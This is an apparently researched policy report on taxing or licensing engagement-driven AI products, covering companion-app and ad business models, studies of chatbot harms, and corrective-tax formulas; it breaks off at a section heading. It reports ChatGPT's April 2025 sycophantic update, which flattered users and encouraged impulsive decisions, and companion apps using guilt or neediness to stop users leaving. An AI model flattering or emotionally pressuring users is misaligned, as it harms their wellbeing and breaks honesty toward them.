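# Corrective Taxes and Licensing for Engagement-Driven AI Products

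## What engagement-driven AI products are, and what a tax or licence would do

An engagement-driven AI product earns its maker more when people use it longer or more often, and the maker tunes it to increase that use. The main kinds are companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant; general assistants that carry advertising; and feeds in which machine learning picks what each person sees next. Governments have long put special taxes on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks and required licences for casinos and bars, partly because these products cause harm that their prices don't reflect. A tax or licence for engagement-driven AI would extend that reasoning to chatbots and feeds.

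The definition needs both parts. A company that sells programmers the use of a language model by the token (a piece of text, often part of a word) also earns more with every use, but its customers are paying to get a job done and would be glad to use fewer tokens. This report is about products whose makers gain simply from people spending more time on them.

### Companion chatbots

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, many of which its users create. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported that it had an audience of 20 million people a month, most of them Gen Z or younger. The site also reported several US lawsuits over alleged harm to children. Character.AI later announced that it would ban under-18s from conversations, starting on 25 November 2025.

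According to Sacra's investor research note *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Character.AI lets people chat for free and turns its heaviest users into subscribers at $9.99 a month, while its rival Replika asks for money up front and so starts with fewer users. Long use therefore earns Character.AI money indirectly, because hours of free chat produce the attachment that later sells the subscription. Once someone has subscribed, a further hour brings in no more revenue and uses computing power. Sacra estimates that Character.AI spends millions of dollars a month running its models. It also reports that the company is testing advertisements in its social feed, where extra time would earn money directly.

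MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie (Xingye in China), earns income from subscriptions, virtual items and advertising. In the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, MiniMax says it spreads each subscription fee evenly over the membership period, however much the member chats. It records income from consumable virtual items, which users buy with credits, when the user consumes them, and records advertising income mostly when a user views or clicks an advertisement. An extra hour of use therefore adds no subscription income, but it can add income from virtual items and advertising.

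MiniMax's consumer apps, which include Talkie and a video generator, had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. About 1.8 million of them paid, or roughly one in sixteen. Running the models made up more than 90 percent of the company's cost of sales. A companion-app maker in that position has a strong interest in keeping the users who will eventually pay or click, much more than in keeping everybody. Revenue is still small, though TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, reported that MiniMax's consumer apps brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, double the figure a year earlier.

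### General assistants that carry advertising

ChatGPT is the obvious example. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and a little over 100 million people pay for it, according to a Chinese business commentary, Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Advertising is a way to earn money from those who don't pay. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test advertisements on the free version and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. The more expensive plans have no advertisements.

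OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes advertisements that appear below replies and are chosen to fit the conversation. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests an opening bid of $3 to $5 per click. Each additional reply is another place to put an advertisement, so a longer conversation can earn OpenAI more.

Two details weaken that link. By August 2026 most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases, so an extra reply earns money only if it makes one of those more likely. OpenAI's rules also keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics. If the rules hold, a user who spends half the night talking about a divorce earns the company little or nothing that night. The rules cover the conversations that most resemble companionship, but those conversations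 may still build a habit that brings the user back to ask about subjects that can carry advertisements, such as hotels.

Subscriptions create the opposite incentive. As Huxiu points out, a subscriber on the $20 Plus plan who spends more time on ChatGPT adds to OpenAI's computing bill but not to its income, unless they upgrade. The same assistant can therefore be engagement-driven for one user and not for another. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in February, it let free users turn them off in return for a smaller daily allowance (OpenAI, 2026).

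The incentive from advertising still seems small. ChatGPT's advertising was running at $1 billion a year in late August 2026 and $3 billion in early December, though OpenAI extrapolated the second figure from one day's revenue, on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days in the United States. Even the higher figure is about 6 percent of the company's revenue, which *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put at roughly $50 billion a year. Spread over a billion weekly users, $3 billion is about $3 per user a year, while a Plus subscriber pays $240.

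Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a forecast given to investors that OpenAI's advertising will bring in $100 billion in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users. That is about $36 per user, some twelve times the present figure. OpenAI could get there through higher prices or better-targeted advertisements, but longer use would certainly help.

OpenAI denies that it tunes for this. Its January announcement included the pledge "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which, if true, takes ChatGPT outside the second half of the definition. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), that pledge is harder to keep than the company's other promises about advertising. Axios notes that critics of the wider industry say advertising has rewarded technology companies for keeping people online as long as possible. Anthropic, a rival, has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements.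 According to press reports summarised by Huxiu, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo to put work that raises revenue soon ahead of growth in user numbers. These pressures don't show that OpenAI has broken its pledge, but they do mean that the pledge will cost the company more to keep each year. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it.

### Feeds ranked by machine learning

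Short-video apps are the oldest and by far the most profitable of the three. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to watch each available clip to the end, like it or share it, and the app plays the clips with high scores. Advertisements run between clips, so the app can sell more of them when people watch more.

Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video companies, averaged 410.2 million daily users in 2025. Its advertising income per daily user was 198.6 yuan, a little under $30, up from 181.3 yuan the year before. The number of daily users rose by less than 3 percent and income per user by nearly 10 percent, so most of the growth in advertising income came from earning more per person. The totals don't show how much of that increase came from longer viewing, more advertisements or higher advertising prices. OpenAI's plan for 2030 implies earning more from each weekly user than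 Kuaishou now earns in advertising from each daily user.

### How engagement signals shape a chatbot

A feed's ranking model learns more or less continuously from what people watch. User signals influence a chatbot less directly, through training and then through the choice between versions. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) because it went wrong in April 2025. The account comes only from the company. Sycophancy here means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honest answers.

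OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to predict text, and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model produces replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of reply more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. One can picture the total score as a weighted sum,

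score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

where the company chooses the weights. Raising the weight on one signal reduces the relative pull of all the others.

In its late April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The chatbot's better use of its memory of past conversations may also have increased flattery in some cases. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

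After training, OpenAI also screens a candidate model before release by giving it to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing version, a method known as an A/B test. It looks at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and what it calls "usage patterns". Many consumer apps run the same kind of test but judge versions by retention, the share of users who come back after, say, a week. These apps keep the versions that people return to, whatever their reasons for returning.

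Users in the test liked the new model, and it did well on the standard evaluations. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because of the positive results. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

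The episode shows that a company can make a chatbot worse for its users by training on what those users reward, even without advertising. It is limited evidence about engagement-driven products, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements in 2025 and a thumbs-up measures approval rather than time spent. OpenAI also cannot say how much each of the changes contributed. Its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted at the time, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback", and advertising gives a company one more reason to focus on the short term.

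Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI can drop them whenever it chooses.

### Taxes, levies and licences

Economists use the term *internality* for a cost that people impose on their future selves and fail to take into account, as smokers do when they keep putting off quitting. Internalities can arise when what a user rewards today differs from what the same user would want on reflection. An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller, such as noise from a party that keeps the neighbours awake. Heavy chatbot use might involve both, if a person loses sleep and work to it and their family has to deal with the consequences. Researchers have only begun to measure how often that happens.

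A *corrective tax*, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax set to match the uncounted cost. Suppose each car entering a city centre at rush hour delays other drivers by $5 worth of their time. A $5 charge makes each driver take that delay into account, and drivers whose trips are worth the extra $5 still go. The aim is to remove the trips that cost more than they are worth, so a tax that ended all driving would be far too high.

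An *excise tax* is a tax on one kind of good or service, such as beer, whereas a general sales tax covers many kinds. Most corrective taxes are excises, though governments also levy excises simply to raise money. A *usage levy* is a charge per unit of use, such as a per-mile road toll. For an AI product, the unit could be a minute, a message or a token.

The *taxable base* is the quantity to which the tax rate applies. A government can tax beer by the litre, by its alcohol content or by its price, and brewers will respond differently to each. Only a tax on alcohol content gives them a direct reason to brew weaker beer. Choosing a base is at least as hard for AI. A tax on advertising revenue would miss a companion app funded by subscriptions. A tax on minutes of use would fall on ChatGPT's Plus subscribers as well as its free users, although OpenAI has a financial reason to keep only the free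 users talking.

*Licensing* regulates a product through permission instead of price. A bar may sell alcohol only while it holds a licence, and it can lose the licence for serving minors. A regulator could likewise require approval before a chatbot's launch, and could make tests like those OpenAI adopted voluntarily a condition of staying on the market. Licensing gives the regulator more control over a product's design than a tax, which leaves the maker to decide how to respond, but that control helps only if the regulator knows what to require.

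As of early December 2026, no government appears to tax AI products specifically for the engagement they generate. The closest laws are Chicago's and Illinois's charges on social media companies and the safety rules for companion chatbots in California and New York. The chatbot rules require operators to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, but they do not impose a tax or a licence.

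## How much harm these products cause, and to whom

To set a corrective tax, a government must estimate how much harm one more hour or session of use causes and put a price on it. A finding that heavy users are lonelier than light users can't provide that estimate, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more. The ideal study would change people's use at random, follow them for a year or more, and measure outcomes that cost money, such as missed work or medical treatment. None of the main chatbot studies does all of this, though research on social media comes closer.

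How much harm a product causes also depends on what it is compared with. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define harm as leaving people worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A tax on hours suits a product whose extra hours do people more harm than good. If a companion is harmful only in comparison with a more responsibly designed one, taxing every hour is a poorly targeted way to get the better design.

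### Giving people a chatbot at random

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is one of the few trials to compare a chatbot with an activity that involved no AI. The researchers recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score covering friendships, family and belonging. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

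The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 62 percent of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while 22 percent of the Replika group said they had kept chatting.

This trial found no harm, but with about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread), so it could easily have missed a modest harm. Its participants were also paid to chat and had not sought out a companion. The trial is decent evidence that using Replika for ten minutes a day over three weeks does no dramatic harm to an ordinary adult, but it is weak evidence about people who talk to it for hours every night.

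A much larger trial narrows the range. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model warmer and more likely to talk about itself and its feelings, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They also assigned some participants to discuss personal matters and others government policy.

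The relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05). But attachment increased. People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about the same amount. People also found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but as the novelty wore off, that lead shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session.

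Psychologists who study addiction look for a split between wanting something and liking it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person falls into this group for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

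This is the nearest thing in the chatbot literature to a harm rate, but multiplying it by the number of users would not give a reliable count of people harmed, because the classification rests on the direction of people's questionnaire answers over four weeks. Someone who felt a little sadder at the end of each week and enjoyed the chats a little less would qualify, and that is far from clinical dependency. The rate also can't be used to set a levy on usage. Everyone had the same short daily sessions, so the trial measured the effect of a design and can't show the effect of an extra hour of use.

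### Whether harm rises with hours

The best-known evidence on time spent with chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

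People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The coefficients on daily time were small, at 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5).

Participants chose how much extra time to spend chatting, so these figures do not establish how much harm each extra minute causes. Whatever led some of them to chat for 20 minutes a day may also have made them lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues cannot say whether the small average fall in loneliness over the month came from ChatGPT or from the time of year. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper from the same study, report that 2,539 people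 signed up, so more than 60 percent did not complete the trial.

The effect of conversation content is less clear than the effect of time spent. Fang and colleagues found that, at equal use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the AI than people who chose their own topics. Among the heaviest users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI. The results may conflict partly because the first trial compared personal topics with freely chosen ones, while the second compared emotional conversations with policy debates. The evidence does not yet justify a tax that singles out emotional conversation as harmful.

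Four weeks is also short for a harm that people expect to build up slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were using chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being. The researchers attributed most of this link to time spent with other people in person. Someone one standard deviation higher in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time in company, and people with less company were less happy. The resulting loss of well-being was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations.

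The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't distinguish people who neglected their friends for a chatbot from people who lost touch with friends and then turned to one. Heavier chatbot use at the first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. Only 37 percent of the original group came back, mostly because many of the others had left the recruitment site, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment can't recover the missing users' answers.

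Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they joined the Replika forums. The controls were similar people who discussed ChatGPT-style chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The results were mixed. Replika users' posts came to contain more language of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people and more expressions of grief. People often download a companion when something in their life has gone wrong, and matching them on their earlier posts only partly accounts for this.

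### Apps that hold on to people who say goodbye

Some use is clearly unwanted because the user has just said they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four rounds of messages, said goodbye and recorded the reply. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used guilt, neediness, teasing hints or some other pressure to stay. The shares were 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, was manipulative. Flourish is marketed as a wellness aid and is legally a public benefit corporation.

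De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast as a sign that an app's purpose shapes how it behaves. That seems plausible, but the rates don't neatly match how the apps make money. Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate. Users also write many of the characters on some of these apps, so a clingy goodbye may come from a character's author instead of the company.

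The same researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. After a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds, and the other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

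This result comes closer than any other chatbot evidence to measuring an internality in units of time, and the amount is small. Weighting each tactic by how often the apps used it gives about 40 extra seconds per manipulative reply. Since a little over a third of goodbyes drew such a reply, that is about 15 seconds per goodbye, and only 12 to 23 percent of chats in the conversation records the researchers examined contained a goodbye at all. A tax based on those seconds would hardly be worth collecting. The harm could be larger for someone who has grown attached to a companion over months and gets the same plea every night, but the experiment used a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot.

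### What social media research adds

Economists have measured social media in minutes and dollars, which is what a tax needs, and their evidence applies directly to feeds.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Some were offered $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which shows that current use increases later use. Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment, and cut their use by 22 minutes a day. People who were already spending as much time as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits.

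Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these responses and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. This measures the internality in a usable unit, but the estimate depends on the model, the participants had volunteered for a study of their screen time, and the experiment ran in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. It is unknown whether the share is similar for companion chatbots. The Replika trial gives some reason to expect a lower one, since most participants stopped using the chatbot as soon as the trial ended, though people who choose a companion for themselves may behave differently.

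Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a cost separate from self-control problems. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when the students were asked to suppose that others at their university would deactivate too, users would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

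Many students seem to have used the apps mainly because being the only one absent was worse. Each user makes it a little harder for others who want to quit, which is an externality in the strict sense. The figures come from students at an age when missing out matters a great deal, and they depend on participants believing that the others really would leave. They probably carry over poorly to companion chatbots, which people mostly use alone, so going without one doesn't cut them off from their friends.

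### Costs to users and costs to other people

Most of the harm researchers have measured falls on users. Dependence, unwanted time on the product and lower well-being are internalities if users fail to foresee them, but a person who knowingly gives up sleep for a conversation has no internality. A tax on internalities rests on the claim that people misjudge their own interests, which many voters and economists accept for nicotine but may not accept for conversation.

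The case for externalities rests mainly on argument so far. Zhang and colleagues point out that relationships are reciprocal, so when someone spends their evenings with a chatbot, a partner or friend loses company too. Knox and colleagues sort possible harms into harms to the user, to the user's relationships and to society, and describe most of their causal claims as hypotheses. None of the chatbot trials surveyed participants' partners, parents or friends, which would be the obvious way to test for harm to relationships. Costs to health services, schools and employers are also unmeasured.

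Feeds differ from chatbots because the pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues measured already falls on people other than the user. A tax on feeds could therefore be justified partly by harm to others, while a tax on companion chatbots would for now be justified almost entirely by the harm users do to themselves.

### A small group of heavy users

The harm seems to be spread unevenly. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for emotional cues such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users showed these cues rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An emotional cue isn't a harm, but the trial showed a similar pattern in outcomes. The participants who used ChatGPT most reported less contact with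 other people and more dependence by the end.

Many people use AI for companionship, but few use it heavily. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third of adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily.

The evidence on who is vulnerable is less clear. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to attach to others finished the month lonelier, and that those who had used companion apps before became more dependent. Guingrich and Graziano split their chatbot users by mental health, loneliness and self-esteem, and the 31 more vulnerable users reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. Comparing groups that small could miss even a sizeable difference.

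People who are attached to a companion app may also become attached to other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of companion apps talk to a plain study chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. Any harm from attachment may therefore continue when a susceptible user moves from a companion app to a general assistant.

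If heavy users bear most of the harm, the average harm per hour is misleading. Suppose the first half hour a day is harmless and the fourth hour is damaging. A flat charge per minute would then take money from millions of people who are unharmed and could still be too low for the few who are harmed. Heavy users are also likely to be overrepresented among the minority who pay for these products, so the makers have the most to lose from discouraging heavy use.

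### Measured benefits

There is reasonably good evidence that companion chatbots benefit their users in the short run. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reviews experiments, several of them his own, in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief came back each day for a week but didn't accumulate. Another experiment in the review found that daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texts with a chatbot. A six-week study of students found that a wellness companion improved well-being compared with no app. In one survey, 3 percent of Replika users said it had helped keep them from suicide.

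A corrective tax should be lower if the product has benefits that users overlook or that go to other people, such as a suicide prevented or an isolated person who becomes better company for their family. If these benefits were large enough, the right policy would be a subsidy. The comfort users feel doesn't justify a lower tax, because it is already part of their reason for opening the app.

The comfort users get from companion apps is a reason against any measure that takes the apps away altogether. According to De Freitas, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and only the loss of a pet more. After Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, its users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. A tax that drove a companion app out of business would inflict the same loss on its most attached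 users.

### Numbers that could enter a tax rate

For feeds, the 31 percent of use that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute to self-control problems could be used almost directly to set a tax rate, once someone converts the unwanted time into money. The valuations from Bursztyn and colleagues are harder to use because they cover a whole platform over four weeks. They show whether students would rather be without TikTok, but not how much harm an additional hour on it does.

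For chatbots, there are findings that could feed an estimate of harm, but no estimate yet. The time coefficients of Fang and colleagues would give a harm per unit of use if the relationship were causal and a point of loneliness had a monetary value. The one-in-23 figure from Kirk and colleagues would give a harm per exposed user if researchers followed those people to see whether they lost sleep, jobs or relationships. Until then, policymakers would have to borrow the rate for a chatbot tax from social media or set it by judgement.

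The rarest harms may matter most, and no trial of a few thousand people could detect them. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million. If companion chatbots caused just one additional death a year per million users, the harm would amount to more than $10 per user a year, over three times what ChatGPT now earns from advertising per weekly user. Several lawsuits allege such deaths, but nobody knows the rate. Some Replika users credit the app with keeping them alive, so it is uncertain whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

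Children are the other large gap in the evidence. These chatbot trials and surveys recruited adults, but roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion. No trial has tested an assistant that carries advertising either, since the ChatGPT trial took place before OpenAI introduced any. A trial that paid existing heavy users to cut back, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did with social media, would provide the missing estimate of harm per hour at modest expense. Chatbot companies could run it most easily because they already have the usage records.

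## How high a corrective tax should be

Economists trace corrective taxes, and the rule that the rate should equal the harm from one more unit, to Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou pointed out that investors focus on their own earnings, so they put too much money into businesses that impose costs on other people. For example, he agreed with the playwright Bernard Shaw that the alcohol trade should bear the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary, and he saw taxes as an obvious way to make it do so.

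A corrective tax should be based on the harm from the last hour people still use once the tax is in place. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) proposes taxing platforms for capturing attention, at a rate equal to the gap between the cost to society and the cost to the platform at the efficient level of use. If harm per hour rises with use, a rate based on today's use would be too high, because the tax removes some of the most harmful hours.

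It must also be harm that users fail to take into account. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, model someone who gives future costs only a fraction β of the weight they would choose in advance. If an hour costs this person p now and c later, the tax that corrects the choice is

t = ((1 − β) / β) × (c + p).

For a free chatbot, p is zero. Suppose an hour of late-night chat costs a user $1 in tiredness the next day, and the user gives that cost 90 percent of its proper weight. The right tax is then about 11 cents, slightly more than 10 cents because the user discounts the tax too. A tax of the whole $1 would be nine times the right amount.

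### When users differ

Pigou's rule gives a single rate only if everyone's extra hour does the same harm. With chatbots, the harm seems to differ from person to person. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that the best uniform rate in such cases is the average harm per hour, weighted by how much each person cuts back when the price rises.

To see why, suppose the tax is t an hour and the government raises it by a cent. Some users drop an hour. That hour was worth only about t to them, or they would have paid the tax and kept it. Dropping it therefore loses t of enjoyment and avoids h, the harm the hour would have done. Raising the tax is worthwhile as long as the avoided harm, added up over all the dropped hours, is larger than the lost enjoyment. The two are equal when

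t = (b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …),

where h is each user's uncounted harm per hour and b is the number of hours that user cuts per $1 of tax.

An invented example shows how the weights work. An app has 950 ordinary users, who each spend 10 hours a month on it and come to no harm, and 50 heavy users, who each spend 60 hours a month and suffer $2 of uncounted harm per hour. For every $1 of tax per hour, an ordinary user cuts 4 hours a month and a heavy user cuts 20. Harm per hour is constant, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the maker adds the whole tax to the price.

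For each $1 of hourly tax, ordinary users as a group cut 3,800 hours and heavy users cut 1,000. The best uniform tax is therefore (1,000 × $2) / 4,800, or about $0.42 an hour. It avoids $833 of harm a month, but users lose enjoyment worth $417, so the net gain is about $417. A tax on heavy users alone could be the full $2 an hour. Each heavy user would cut their use from 60 hours to 20, and the net gain would be $2,000. Ordinary users, whose use does no harm, would pay three-quarters of the revenue from the uniform tax.

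Now suppose heavy users are harder to deter, and each cuts only 4 hours per $1. The harm per hour is unchanged, but the best uniform rate falls to $0.10.

| Who pays, and how heavy users respond | Best rate per hour | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone; heavy users cut 20 hours per $1 | $0.42 | $417 |
| Heavy users only; they cut 20 hours per $1 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Everyone; heavy users cut 4 hours per $1 | $0.10 | $20 |
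| Heavy users only; they cut 4 hours per $1 | $2.00 | $400 |

A government that ignored the weights and divided total harm by total hours would set the tax at $0.48 an hour in both cases. That is close to the best rate when heavy users respond strongly, but when they respond weakly, it leaves people $269 a month worse off than no tax. Struyven (2012) makes the same point about road tolls in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT course notes. A toll should be lower if it mostly takes the cleanest cars off the road. If dependence on a chatbot makes people hard to deter, the best uniform tax could be very low even though the harm is serious.

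Diamond's simple average also assumes that one person's use doesn't affect how much others want to use the product. In Struyven's counterexample, one driver cares about the toll and another cares about traffic. A toll that takes the first driver off the road brings the second onto it, so the best toll is zero even though the drivers harm each other. Feeds probably work the opposite way, because when one person leaves, others have less reason to stay. If fear of missing out keeps many students on feeds, as Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* reports, a tax on everyone should reduce use by more than experiments on individuals suggest. People mostly use companion chatbots alone, so Diamond's simple average fits those products better.

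### The soda tax formula

The most complete attempt to turn these ideas into an actual rate concerns sugary drinks. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages*, add up the internality, the externality and the cost of burdening the poor. In simplified form,

tax = internality × (1 + s) + externality − cost of burdening the poor,

where s is an extra weight for benefits that go to poorer people. The internality and externality are averages that give more weight to people who respond more to price, as in Diamond's formula.

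The externality comes mainly from health insurance. Two studies estimate that sugary drinks cost the health system about 1 cent per ounce, and insurers and taxpayers cover roughly 85 percent of such costs. Drinkers therefore impose a cost of about 0.8 cents per ounce on others.

The internality was harder to estimate. Allcott and his co-authors surveyed American households about their nutrition knowledge and whether they drank more soda than they thought they should. They compared each household's purchases with those of similar households that had better knowledge and more self-control. They predicted that the average household would drink 31 to 37 percent less if it had perfect self-control and knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian. They then converted this excess into money, in effect by estimating the price rise that would make people cut back by the same amount. Their estimates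 ranged from 0.91 to 2.14 cents per ounce, depending on the assumptions, and their rough calculation uses 1 cent.

They raise that figure by 20 percent because their calculation gives more weight to a dollar of benefit when it goes to a poorer household, and poorer households benefit most from the correction. Those households have larger internalities and cut back by more ounces when the price rises. They then subtract about 0.5 cents because poorer households also drink more soda and so pay more of the tax, and a dollar lost by a poorer household gets more weight too. The total is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5, or about 1.5 cents per ounce, which is 18 cents on a 12-ounce can. Their full model gives a range of 1 to 2.1 cents. Most American cities with a soda tax charged 1 cent at the time.

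If the government counts only externalities, the best soda tax falls to about 0.4 cents. The government could not calculate a tax on companion chatbots this way, because no one has measured their costs to other people.

### A rough rate for feeds

Excess social media use can be roughly converted to money in the same way. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, use fell by 56 minutes a day in response to a payment that The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) puts at $2.50 an hour. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a summary of the same research, attributes 48 minutes a day to self-control problems. If people respond in proportion to the price, removing those 48 minutes would take about $2.10 an hour.

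With a tax of that size, the participants would still spend a little under two hours a day on these apps, so the average participant would owe nearly $4 a day, or about $1,400 a year. Kuaishou earns less than $30 a year in advertising per daily user. American advertising prices are higher, but not plausibly by enough to cover the tax, so a feed could not absorb it and stay free.

The estimate is probably too high. Habits take time to fade, so a permanent price should reduce use by more than a three-week payment did, and a smaller charge would be enough to cut the same 48 minutes. People may also react differently to paying a charge than to earning a bonus. But even a rate of $1 would cost each user several hundred dollars a year.

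Most of that money would be transferred without correcting anything. At $2.10 an hour, the average user gains about 86 cents a day from better choices, less than a quarter of what that user pays in tax. The burden on the poor could therefore be a much larger deduction than it is for soda. Soda buyers respond fairly strongly to price (a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by about 1.4 percent), so the benefits of a soda tax are large relative to the payments.

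### Telling bias from taste

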